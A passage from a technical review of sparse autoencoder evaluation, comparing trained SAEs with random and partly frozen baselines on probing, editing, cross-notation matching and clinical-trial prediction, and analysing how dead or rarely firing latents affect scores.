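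A likely reason for the failure at layer 19 is that the edit comes too late. RAVEL changes the activation at the city's name, but by layer 19 of 26, the model may already have copied the facts it needs from there to later tokens. On Llama, the test itself may also be a problem. Chanin reports that SAEBench's version of RAVEL uses cities and prompts fixed for Gemma-2-2B and includes no dataset for Llama. Korznikov and colleagues must have adapted the test somehow, and questions that don't suit the model would also pull scores towards 0.5.

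Of the 30 editing comparisons, 20 show a significant difference. Twelve of those 20 come from layer 19 and Llama, where scores barely vary between seeds, so even a gap of 0.02 can be significant without meaning much. Eight of the ten comparisons without a significant difference also come from there, including all five for JumpReLU at layer 19. The editing test is informative only at layer 12, where the trained SAE is significantly better in eight of ten comparisons. Both exceptions are soft-frozen decoders, which have learned a good deal.

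### Follow-up work and the narrower claim

In a later audit, Chanin cites the study as showing that random-feature baselines match trained SAEs on AutoInterp, probing and editing. He didn't repeat its experiments, but he tested a wholly random SAE, which did clearly worse than a trained one on all three. The two findings are compatible because most of the baselines that matched trained SAEs weren't wholly random.

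Vafaii and colleagues provide some evidence that the metrics respond to better learning. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It computes each code iteratively, making latents that explain the same part of the activation compete with one another, and it corrects for the slow learning of rare features. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it beat the SAEs they compared it with on sparse probing and RAVEL. With about 524,000 latents, it matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on probing after training on about 6 million tokens.

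BeFOND's probe scores kept rising as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while those of the other SAEs mostly levelled off. Chance matches in a large dictionary wouldn't produce that difference alone, because they should give dictionaries of the same width about the same score however they learned. But Vafaii and colleagues didn't include a frozen version of their method, so it remains unclear how much of its score a partly random dictionary could reach.

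Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. They ended the first version of their abstract by claiming that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and in a short summary posted with it they wrote that SAEs are "barely better than random baselines". In the current abstract, they conclude only that the standard metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments support this narrower conclusion much better, because a metric on which a partly random SAE scores nearly as high as a trained one can't certify that the trained one has learned meaningful features, whether or not it has.

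The narrower claim, that the metrics can't establish whether an SAE has found real features, conflicts with an inference elsewhere in the paper. TopK recovered almost all the features in the easier synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions scored about as well as its trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic data. But if the narrower claim is right, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find real features. TopK might be better at finding features in real activations too, even if these tests don't detect it.

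They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design and uses these metrics to claim that it learns something meaningful should also train all three baselines with the same data and settings. The frozen decoder should start from the covariance directions and the other two from uniform ones. The researcher should score the new SAE and the baselines on the metrics that the claim relies on, with several seeds where possible.

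One run in the study took about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, so testing a new design and three baselines with three seeds each would take about six days on one A100. Three seeds are enough to detect large gaps, but narrowing the confidence interval for the main probing gap to ±0.02 would take about ten seeds per variant.

Finally, they recommend reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail. The protocol doesn't require it, but for RAVEL a researcher should also check that the trained SAE scores well above 0.5 at the chosen layer.

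## Task comparisons against a wholly random dictionary

The baselines of Korznikov and colleagues all kept some trained part of the SAE. Two studies from 2026 instead replaced the whole encoder with random directions and a sparsity rule, then used the resulting codes for practical tasks that need no decoder.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, match items between collections that describe the same things in different notations. For example, a query might be a maths problem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the candidates might be all the problems in Metamath, a very different-looking proof language. The researchers remove names and comments so that only the mathematics can identify a problem. Other tasks match columns of database tables, programs in seven programming languages, classes in two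 knowledge graphs (databases of facts), and academic-conference terms in Chinese, Russian or Arabic with English ones.

On most tasks the score is the mean reciprocal rank. The value for each query is 1 if the right candidate ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and the score is the average over queries.

Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, reads each item in its usual context. A Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents encodes the layer-20 activation at each of the item's tokens, and the researchers average these codes into one code per item. They then multiply each latent $j$ by a weight borrowed from text search, the inverse document frequency:

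$$\mathrm{idf}_j = \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items in a reference collection and $n_j$ is the number of those items on which latent $j$ fires. With 1,000 items, a latent that fires on all of them gets a weight of 0, and one that fires on 9 gets 4.6. The candidate whose weighted code has the highest cosine with the query's ranks first. The procedure uses no labels.

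For the control, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with 131,072 random directions and a single threshold, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They set the threshold so that about as many coordinates fire per token as in the SAE (122.6 on average, compared with 127.8), although the firing is spread much less evenly.

Yang and colleagues wrote down a decision rule before running the control, though after seeing their main results. If the weighted SAE was significantly ahead of the weighted random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 tests, they would keep the paper's title. If the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE on at least 8, they would instead describe their contribution as rarity weighting of sparse codes. The SAE was ahead on 16 of the 17 tests they eventually counted and tied on the other.

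| Task | Dense activation | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Programs, seven languages | 0.454 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| Table columns | 0.766 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.856 |
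| YAGO to Wikidata (knowledge graphs) | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Chinese to English | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Russian to English | 0.644 | 0.448 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Arabic to English | 0.595 | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.722 |

Some of the 17 tests are related, so they don't amount to 17 separate confirmations. Seven cover different programming languages in one benchmark, where the gaps run from 0 to 0.16, and two score the same table columns in different ways. But the gaps on formal mathematics and the cross-lingual tasks are between 0.10 and 0.55, with confidence intervals well above zero. The SAE also does better by about 0.1 on three biomedical tests added later.

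The researchers designed the weighting with SAEs in mind, and on HOL Light it lowers the random dictionary's score from 0.484 to 0.349. But even with whichever weighting gives it the higher score on each task, the random dictionary beats the SAE only on C# programs, where it leads by 0.004 without the weighting.

### Without the weights, the order can reverse

In the two unweighted columns, by contrast, the SAE scores below the random dictionary on all three cross-lingual tasks, by 0.20 on Russian, and also on Lean to Metamath. It scores higher on most of the other tasks, usually by a few hundredths. The bootstrap tests of Yang and colleagues don't compare these two columns, but their intervals for other comparisons on the same cross-lingual queries are about ±0.05, so at least the Russian and Arabic gaps are probably real.

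The SAE does badly here because a few latents that fire on almost everything dominate the cosine. One of them, automatically described as "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99 per cent of tokens in a general text collection. Without weights, it is among the five largest contributors to the cosine in 99 per cent of the correct matches the researchers examined. Latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens contribute 56 to 91 per cent of the unweighted cosine, depending on the task, but at most 6 per cent of the weighted cosine.

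A made-up case with three latents shows how this produces wrong matches. The first latent fires on every item, and the other two stand for rare concepts.

| Item | Latent 1 (common) | Latent 2 (rare) | Latent 3 (rare) | Cosine with query | Cosine after removing latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 10 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Right answer | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 0 |

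The wrong answer shares no rare concept with the query but ranks first because its common latent is similar in strength to the query's. Setting that latent's weight to zero corrects the ranking.

This affects the unweighted random dictionary less because the cosines between its codes roughly follow those between the dense activations, the original vectors before encoding. Suppose two activations have the same length and a random direction fires on about one activation in a thousand, as here. If the activations have a cosine of 0.9, about 44 per cent of the coordinates that fire on one also fire on the other. At a cosine of 0.8, the share is about 26 per cent. More similar activations therefore get more similar codes, with some noise. This fits the table, where the unweighted random dictionary scores below the dense activation on every task but never falls as far as the SAE does on Russian.

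Rarity weighting improves the SAE's scores on every task, but improves the random dictionary's scores on only some. An SAE latent that seldom fires may represent an unusual concept, such as fees and payments, so it makes sense to count it more heavily when two items share it. A random direction that seldom fires has no such meaning and may simply point away from the average activation. The weights still raise the random dictionary's scores on the cross-lingual tasks by 0.05 to 0.09, perhaps because they reduce the influence of something all the activations share.

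The comparison therefore tests a dictionary together with a readout rule. The cosine gives each coordinate influence in proportion to its size and can't learn to ignore any of them. A classifier fitted on labels could learn to ignore the notation latent, so it might not need the weights. The unweighted SAE scores low on Russian even though its code contains the information, since the weighted score of 0.765 comes from the same code. Training has produced coordinates worth weighting individually, but this helps only if the readout weights them that way.

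The score also depends on which reference collection is used to compute the weights. The main results use the collections being matched. When Yang and colleagues used general text instead, the Lean to Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.190, below the dense activation's 0.210 and close to the random dictionary's 0.156. Weights from 3,000 other Metamath theorems gave a score of 0.588. The large lead on this task therefore depends on weights that reflect which latents are common in this kind of text.

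### The dense activation as the comparator

Both codes are computed from the dense activation, so neither is much use for a task unless it outperforms that activation. The random dictionary never does, with or without weights. The unweighted SAE does worse than the dense activation in 15 of 18 comparisons, and only the weighted SAE outperforms it in every comparison.

A plain cosine between dense activations is a weak baseline, however, because all the activations share a large common part. Yang and colleagues therefore tried several corrections, none of which works on every task. Subtracting the mean activation and the direction of greatest variance raises the dense score on Chinese from 0.650 to 0.760, slightly above the weighted SAE's 0.754. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, ties with the SAE on both knowledge-graph tasks. It also raises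 the dense score to 0.465 on Metamath and 0.786 on HOL Light, but it makes the cross-lingual results much worse.

Compared with the best dense version for each task, the SAE still leads by 0.20 on Metamath, 0.11 on HOL Light and 0.09 on table columns, and the two are nearly level on the other tasks. This comparison favors the dense activation, since someone with no labels wouldn't know which correction to choose. But it shows that much of the SAE's lead over the plain dense cosine on several tasks came from removing the common part.

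On Lean to Metamath, ordinary text search is a much stronger baseline than the random dictionary. The best of three methods that compare the raw strings scores 0.615, only 0.046 below the weighted SAE, which leads the weighted random dictionary by 0.515. On HOL Light, the SAE's lead over text search is larger, at 0.157. The wide lead over random directions is good evidence that the SAE's latents are better coordinates than random ones, but little evidence of how much the SAE adds to simpler tools.

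### Predicting clinical trials

A random dictionary comes much closer to matching an SAE when a classifier can combine many coordinates. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tests predictions about clinical trials from their written protocols, including whether a trial will finish or stop early and how many participants it will enrol. The activations come from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the SAE has 65,536 latents.

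The random dictionary has the same width as the sparse autoencoder's, and its directions are drawn once. Both codes keep only the 24 largest values on each token. A coordinate counts as present in a protocol if it is kept on at least one token, so the classifier's input is only a list of yes/no entries. A third code keeps the two largest of the activation's own 4,096 numbers on each token.

Shen fits a linear model to these entries with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. For enrolment, this method is the Lasso. The table shows balanced accuracy for completion, where guessing gives 50, and the average absolute error, in participants, for enrolment.

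| Code | Completion: coordinates kept | Completion: accuracy | Enrolment: coordinates kept | Enrolment: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 162 | 64.8 | 107 | 363 |
| Random dictionary | 162 | 62.9 | 107 | 379 |
| Random dictionary, all that the Lasso selects | | | 408 | 361 |
| Activation's own numbers, top two | 92 | 56.9 | 28 | 383 |

On completion, the SAE leads the random dictionary by 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.9. Part of that lead comes from a difference in how the two classifiers were fitted. When Shen fitted the SAE's classifier in the same way as the random dictionary's, the SAE's classifier scored 64.0.

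The enrolment task shows how the number of coordinates affects the comparison. Predicting the median for every trial gives an error of 382 participants. The 107 SAE latents reduce this error by 19, while the 107 random directions with the largest weights reduce it by only 3. However, the Lasso originally selected 408 random directions, and using all of them reduces the error by 21. The random code therefore contains about as much information for this task as the SAE code, spread over roughly four times as many coordinates. Shen's two comparisons are both needed, because the equal-sized sets alone would suggest that the random dictionary is almost useless for predicting enrolment, and the full sets alone would hide the SAE's advantage of using fewer coordinates.

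The last row of the table keeps only two values per token and discards their size, so it is not a fair stand-in for the dense activation. Elsewhere, Shen fits a probe to the full dense activations, and it reaches 70.4 on completion, well above every row in the table.

### How often the selected coordinates can be named

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal readability. Shen had a language model name every coordinate that the classifiers selected, then tested the names in several ways:

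| Measure on the completion task | SAE | Random dictionary | Activation's own numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that pass the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that pass the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Correlation of predicted and true strength | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Score on newly written passages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

In the standard test, a second language model is given only the coordinate's name and must pick out the passages on which the coordinate is active from a set of ten active and ten inactive ones. A name passes if its Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, is at least 0.7. The standard test uses the active passages with the strongest activation, while the harder test draws them evenly from weak to strong. For the third row, the second model rates how active the coordinate will be on each passage, from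 0 to 10. For the last row, a language model writes new passages to fit the name, and the score is the probability that the coordinate is more active on one of these than on a passage written for another name, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

The SAE does better than the random dictionary on all four measures, and its lead is largest on the harder test. A few passages that strongly activate a random direction may share a theme, while the passages that activate it weakly are unrelated. Few of the random dictionary's names pass when the test includes these weakly activating passages.

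The gap in naming is probably inflated, because the SAE's latents appear to have passed a similar test before the classifier could choose them. Shen first named 11,082 latents, kept the 1,772 whose names reached a correlation of 0.7 on twelve passages, and built the probes from those. The random dictionary was not screened, and its classifier chose among about 38,000 directions, compared with 1,520 latents. Only 16 per cent of the latents passed the first screening, while 20 per cent of the random directions later passed the standard test. The two tests use different passages and rules, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but an unscreened set of latents might well have scored below 46 per cent.

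A separate experiment with expert labels avoids this problem. Medical annotators labeled the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials for 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen picked the best single coordinate on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The score is F1, which is high only if the coordinate finds most of the trials with the attribute and flags few without it. The best SAE latents averaged 0.40 and the best random directions 0.22. F1 was above 0.5 for 58 attributes with the SAE and 19 with the random dictionary.

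This experiment doesn't rely on names written by a language model, and the SAE's lead barely depends on which latents are eligible. The SAE still had 53 attributes above 0.5 when only the 11,082 latents that Shen had tried to name were eligible. The experiment therefore gives better evidence than the naming tests did that learned latents match human concepts more closely than random directions do. Random directions still do surprisingly well on some attributes, as the frozen encoder did on the one-latent probe.

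In the headline result of *SAE-Audit*, Shen gives a large language model the named concepts and their measured association with the outcome as evidence, and the model's accuracy rises by about 10 points. Reversing the direction of the evidence lowers accuracy. These results show that the content of the evidence matters, but they don't test whether evidence built from random directions would help less.

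### SAE probes against dense probes

For someone who only wants an accurate classifier, the relevant comparison is between the SAE and the dense activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma-2-9B with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For probes on the dense activation, they tried logistic regression and four other methods.

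With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe will beat the dense methods on some task by luck. The researchers therefore did what a practitioner would do, choosing one method per task using validation data and then scoring it on unseen test data. They did this once with only dense methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test score measures the practical value of the SAE. When training data were plentiful, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

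They had expected SAEs to do better in four harder conditions:

- **Few labels:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unequal classes:** between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Changed inputs:** eight tasks in which the test data differ from the training data, for example by being in another language.

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes gave no average improvement at any setting. In the other two, the validation data can't be used to choose a method, so the comparison was between one SAE probe and logistic regression. The SAE probe didn't help with wrong labels and often did worse on changed inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.64 on French text, where guessing gives 0.5. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.

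The result for few labels is the most surprising, given the earlier estimate that a few dozen labels may be enough to find a matching latent. At least two things could explain the discrepancy. The SAEs may have no matching latent for most of the tested concepts. A dense probe with a penalty on its weights may also need far fewer labels than it has weights, particularly when the activations vary a lot along the concept's direction.

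Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, provide some support for the second explanation. They train probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples, with hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Compared with balanced training on the same number of positives, the extra negatives raise the average score of the five best probe types by about 0.05, so a probe can learn from the plentiful class when the other is rare. The study includes SAE probes, but its averages combine several kinds of probe, so they don't show whether SAE latents or dense activations work better with so few positives. The SAE probes also use 1,024 latents, too many to test whether a concept is concentrated in a few.

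Shen compares SAE and dense probes more directly. On four clinical-trial tasks, a probe on the SAE's continuous values and one on the dense activations differed by −1.1, +1.9, −0.7 and +2.0 points, and every confidence interval included zero. This agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes don't reliably improve accuracy. Shen's explainable version, which uses yes/no entries for named concepts, did worse than the dense probe on three of the four tasks, by 5 to 8 points. Readability therefore came with lower accuracy here, though the two probes also differ in how much of the protocol they read.

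Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better. When an SAE probe used each latent's highest value over a whole text, it beat dense probes that read only the last token on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a dense probe that could also use the whole text. However, they ran the main experiments at layer 20 because their dense methods worked best there. At another layer, a few latents might represent a concept, which would help the SAE probe more than the dense one.

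In these experiments, SAEs were more useful for inspecting data than for prediction. A latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and on closer reading the labels often looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe or a dense probe did, perhaps because a classifier using one latent has little capacity to fit errors in its training labels. But logistic regression on dense activations could also flag mislabeled sentences, so the SAE mainly made the problem easier to notice.

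### Why the verdicts differ

The studies hold different things equal. In the table, "active" is the average number of non-zero coordinates per token.

| Comparison | Width | Active | Labeled examples | Coordinates in the readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, SAE and random | 131,072 each | 128 and 123 | none | all | SAE far ahead on most tasks with weights, mixed without |
| Shen, expert attributes, SAE and random | 65,536 each | 24 each | about 500 trials | 1 each | SAE ahead |
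| Shen, enrolment, SAE and random | 65,536 each | 24 each | 1,129 trials | 107 each | SAE ahead |
| Shen, enrolment, SAE and random | 65,536 each | 24 each | 1,129 trials | 107 and 408 | level |
| Shen, completion, SAE and random | 65,536 each | 24 each | 6,000 trials | 162 each | no clear difference |
| Kantamneni, SAE and dense | up to 1 million, and 3,584 | sparse, and all | 2 to 1,024 | 16 or 128, and all | dense level or ahead |

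The SAE outperforms random dictionaries in some comparisons and ties with them in others. The labels and the number of coordinates explain more of this variation than width and sparsity, which are well matched throughout. With one coordinate, the readout works only if that coordinate's direction already matches the concept, and the SAE is clearly better. With hundreds of coordinates and thousands of labels, the classifier can combine random directions into a useful one. Yang's cosine uses every coordinate but has no labels to weight them by, so the quality of the individual coordinates still matters a great deal.

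The tasks also differ in how well they can separate a good code from a poor one. On trial completion, guessing scores 50 and even the dense probe reaches only 70.4, so two codes of quite different quality could score within a few points of each other. Whether a trial stops early depends on funding and recruitment as well as on anything the model represents about the protocol. The matching tasks can separate the codes more sharply, because the answer is in the text and a poor code can rank it far down the list.

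On the same kind of task, an SAE can also beat a random dictionary but lose to a probe on the dense activation. Kantamneni and colleagues apparently assembled the 113-dataset suite on which Chanin's trained SAE clearly beat his random one. The dense probe can combine everything in the activation, including what the SAE discards. A learned dictionary gives better single coordinates than a random one, but a practitioner with labels can train a probe on the whole activation instead.

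## Dead and rarely firing latents

The task comparisons gave the SAE and the random dictionary the same number of latents. But a readout can't use a latent that never fires, so two dictionaries of equal width can differ in how many usable latents they have. Even with equal width and L0, they can also differ in how evenly their latents fire. Either difference can change a score even if learned directions are no better than random ones.

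### Dead on which sample

Researchers call a latent dead if it never or almost never fires on some sample, but their cut-offs and samples differ. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues do so if its firing rate is below one in a million. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), who study image models in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, count the latents that never fired during training, so a latent that fired only in the first epoch doesn't count as dead.

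These rules can give different results for the same latent. A latent that fires on average once per two million tokens is dead by the one-in-a-million rule. But it fires five times on average in 10 million tokens, so it would count as alive under Gao and colleagues' rule more than 99 per cent of the time.

The sample matters even more. If a latent fires on a share $r$ of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that it stays silent on $N$ tokens is

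$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}.$$

The table applies this to a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens. The last column applies it to a whole dictionary whose firing rates follow the long-tailed distribution from the synthetic test. Those rates range from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so no latent in that dictionary is truly dead.

| Tokens in sample | Average firings, one latent | Chance that it stays silent | Share of the dictionary that stays silent |
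|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 29% |
| 128,000 | 1.28 | 28% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A researcher who checked 10,000 tokens would thus report 29 per cent of the latents as dead when none are. This error is probably larger in real samples than the formula implies, because firings cluster. For example, a latent for DNA sequences may fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand documents.

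Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the kind of text sampled as well as the amount. Hindupur and colleagues call the region of activation space where a latent is above zero its receptive field. A latent never fires on a sample if none of the sample's activations lie in that region, so it can be dead on news articles but fire on biology papers. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, the region depends only on the latent's own weights and threshold. A TopK latent must also be among the k largest, so deleting some frequently firing latents from a TopK SAE can make a dead one fire again without any training.

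### How latents die and how training revives them

A silent latent stays silent because it gets no correction. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, $d_i$ for the decoder column of latent $i$, and $w_i$ for its encoder row. The gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert e\rVert^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert e\rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\sigma_i'\,(d_i^\top e)\,x,$$

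where $\sigma_i'$ is the slope of the activation function at that latent. When the latent is off, both $z_i$ and $\sigma_i'$ are zero, and so are both gradients. A latent that is off on every token gets no update from the reconstruction loss. It can recover only by luck, for instance if a shared offset changes or a competitor weakens.

A latent can become dead because a sparsity penalty pushes its values down, because a large early update turns its encoder row away from the data, or, in a TopK SAE, because it never ranks among the $k$ largest. Latents that fire rarely also get less training. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, which used 500 million training tokens, an average latent fires about 1.1 million times, but one that fires once per million tokens has only 500 tokens on which to improve.

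One older remedy is resampling. At intervals during training, researchers give each dead latent new weights, typically pointing toward an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. The latent then fires on some real data and can learn again.

Gao and colleagues avoid the pauses by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the error that uses only the dead latents with the highest values on that token, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the term. The term gives dead latents a gradient that moves them towards what the other latents have missed. The recipe also initializes the encoder as the decoder's transpose.

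In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when they used neither remedy. When they used both, 7 per cent were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, so over a million were still dead. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Recent rates are usually lower, but they vary between set-ups. Filus and Pokuciński used the same training recipe, including a loss term that revives dead latents, for 54 SAEs on activations from three image models, DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. Nearly all the SAEs on CLIP had no dead latents, and the worst had 0.4 per cent. On BLIP2, a TopK SAE with eight latents per dimension and 64 active had 12.1 per cent, while a BatchTopK SAE of the same size had 3.0 per cent.

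Reviving latents by resampling can also make a random baseline less random, because it replaces random directions with pieces of real data. Coates and Ng found in image experiments that random pieces of data make much better dictionaries than Gaussian noise. The auxiliary loss leaves a frozen encoder or decoder unchanged, because it only updates trainable weights.

### Effective width

The effective width of a dictionary is the number of its latents that fire on a given dataset. Reducing this width harms random and learned dictionaries very differently.

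Random directions are interchangeable, so losing most of them only slightly weakens the closest match to a given feature. If 90 per cent of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are dead, the cosine of the closest match falls from about 0.098 to 0.088, by the earlier formula for the best of $m$ random directions. If all the variance lies in 50 dimensions, it falls from 0.61 to 0.55.

A surviving latent is a poor substitute for a dead one, because each learned direction is specific to its feature. Suppose that each latent of a perfect SAE matches one feature, and that 90 per cent of the latents, chosen at random, are dead. For nine features in ten, the best remaining latent is then about as good as a random direction. In the earlier idealised example, one latent classified 97 per cent of cases correctly with the true direction and 57 per cent with the best random one. With 90 per cent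 of its latents dead, the SAE would average about 60 per cent over all features, compared with about 56 per cent for the random dictionary. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 4, even though the surviving latents are still perfect.

A high death rate therefore tends to hide an advantage of learned latents over random projections, and how much it hides depends on which latents die. Rare features get the least training signal, so they are the most likely to end up without a latent, and a benchmark of broad topics may never test for them.

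A correct match can depend heavily on a few rare latents. In their matching experiments, Yang and colleagues broke down the weighted cosine of correct matches into the contributions of single latents. On the knowledge-graph and cross-lingual tasks, latents that fire on fewer than one token in a thousand contributed 87 to 94 per cent of the cosine, and in a typical match one or two latents contributed half of it. If such a latent had died in training, the SAE might well have missed the match. On formal mathematics, 15 to 21 latents contributed half of the cosine, so losing any one of them would matter less.

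Dead latents also affect how to interpret L0. With an L0 of 160 and all 73,728 latents alive, a latent fires on 0.22 per cent of tokens on average. If 90 per cent are dead and L0 stays the same, the live latents must fire ten times as often on average. So two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can differ tenfold in how selective their live latents are.

### Scoring only the latents that fire

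An interpretability score needs examples of a latent firing, so averages usually exclude dead latents. Suppose one dictionary has 900 live latents out of 1,000, whose scores average 0.6, and another has 300 out of 1,000, whose scores average 0.7. The second dictionary has the higher average on live latents, but counting dead latents as zero lowers the averages to 0.54 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

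Both averages are valid. The average over live latents describes a latent that a researcher is likely to come across, and the average over all latents describes the whole dictionary. A comparison that gives only the first should also give the number of live latents. Filus and Pokuciński, for example, assign a score of zero to a latent with no active test images, then average only the non-zero scores. Each of their averages covers at least several hundred latents, so it isn't noisy, but it doesn't measure the latents left out.

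Latents that fire rarely can also be left out of an evaluation, even if they count as alive. The AutoInterp test of Korznikov and colleagues needs up to 65 passages on which a latent fires. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, finding all 65 would take about 65 million tokens of text. On a smaller sample, the test can score only latents that fire more often.

### Silent on the probe data

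A latent can be alive in training and still be useless for a particular probe. For example, a yes/no task with 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each has 128,000 tokens, so a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens fires about 1.3 times in the whole dataset. If half the texts are positive, a classifier that uses only this latent gets at best about 501 of the 1,000 texts right, even if the latent fires only on positive texts.

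The k-sparse probe will never select such a latent, because its average value barely differs between the two classes. The probe therefore chooses from fewer latents than the dictionary contains. In the long-tailed dictionary from the earlier table, about 7 per cent of latents would be silent on this dataset, and many more would fire too rarely to help. Losing these latents matters little for a random dictionary, but it matters for an SAE if one of them represents the tested concept.

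How often a latent fires depends on the text. A latent for legal terminology may fire rarely on web text but often in a dataset about contracts. Rare firing is a more serious problem when the test data differ from the training data in a way the latent can't handle. For example, the "living room" latent of Kantamneni and colleagues missed the French phrase, so it was in effect dead on that task.

### Deaths can't explain the ties

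Korznikov and colleagues report that 0.1 per cent of latents are dead in fully trained SAEs, 0.5 per cent in SAEs with frozen decoders and 1 per cent in SAEs with frozen encoders. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, these shares amount to about 74, 369 and 737. This is too few to change the effective width in practice, and dead latents can't have lowered the trained SAE's scores to the level of the baselines.

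Excluding dead latents from AutoInterp also barely changes the average scores at these rates. If the frozen encoder's dead latents were each given 0.5, the score for guessing, its average would fall by less than 0.01. The three dead-latent rates don't include the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.88 against the trained SAE's 0.90. About 2.6 per cent of its latents would have to be dead for the same correction to lower its average by 0.01.

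One baseline in the study does look entirely dead. This JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B has a frozen decoder whose directions were drawn with the activations' covariance. The table compares it with three related SAEs that differ from it in one or two respects.

| Frozen decoder on Llama, layer 16 | Explained variance | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, covariance | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.485 |
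| JumpReLU, uniform | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.771 | 0.485 |
| BatchTopK, covariance | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| BatchTopK, uniform | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.779 | 0.486 |

A dictionary with no live latents would produce exactly the values in the first row. Its decoder would output the same vector for every token, which explains none of the variance, and a probe on its code would receive only zeros and do no better than guessing. The spread across seeds is also zero on the first three measures, so all three runs must have ended with no live latents.

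The sign of collapse on Llama is the probe score of exactly 0.500 with both one and five latents. Explained variance alone wouldn't establish it. On Gemma's layer 12, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder and covariance directions explains about −0.02 of the variance but still scores 0.652 on the probe, so its latents are alive and carry information.

The thresholds probably caused this. JumpReLU learns them with an approximate gradient, and if they rise above every value in the data, no latent fires and nothing may lower them again. BatchTopK always keeps the largest values in a training batch, so its latents can't all stop firing at once during training. The covariance directions can't fully explain this, because the BatchTopK version in the table works, as do both covariance versions on Gemma.

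The editing score is 0.485 both with no live latents and for the working JumpReLU baseline, so it doesn't reveal the collapse. When every latent is zero, the edit can't transfer any information from Tokyo to Paris, so 0.485 is the score of an empty edit on Llama. Cause should be about 0, which means Isolation must be about 0.97. If the test replaces the city's activation with the decoder's constant output, then erasing that activation leaves nearly all the model's other answers intact. This would support the earlier suspicion that editing at the city's name has little effect at this layer. If the test also adds back the reconstruction error, the edit changes nothing.

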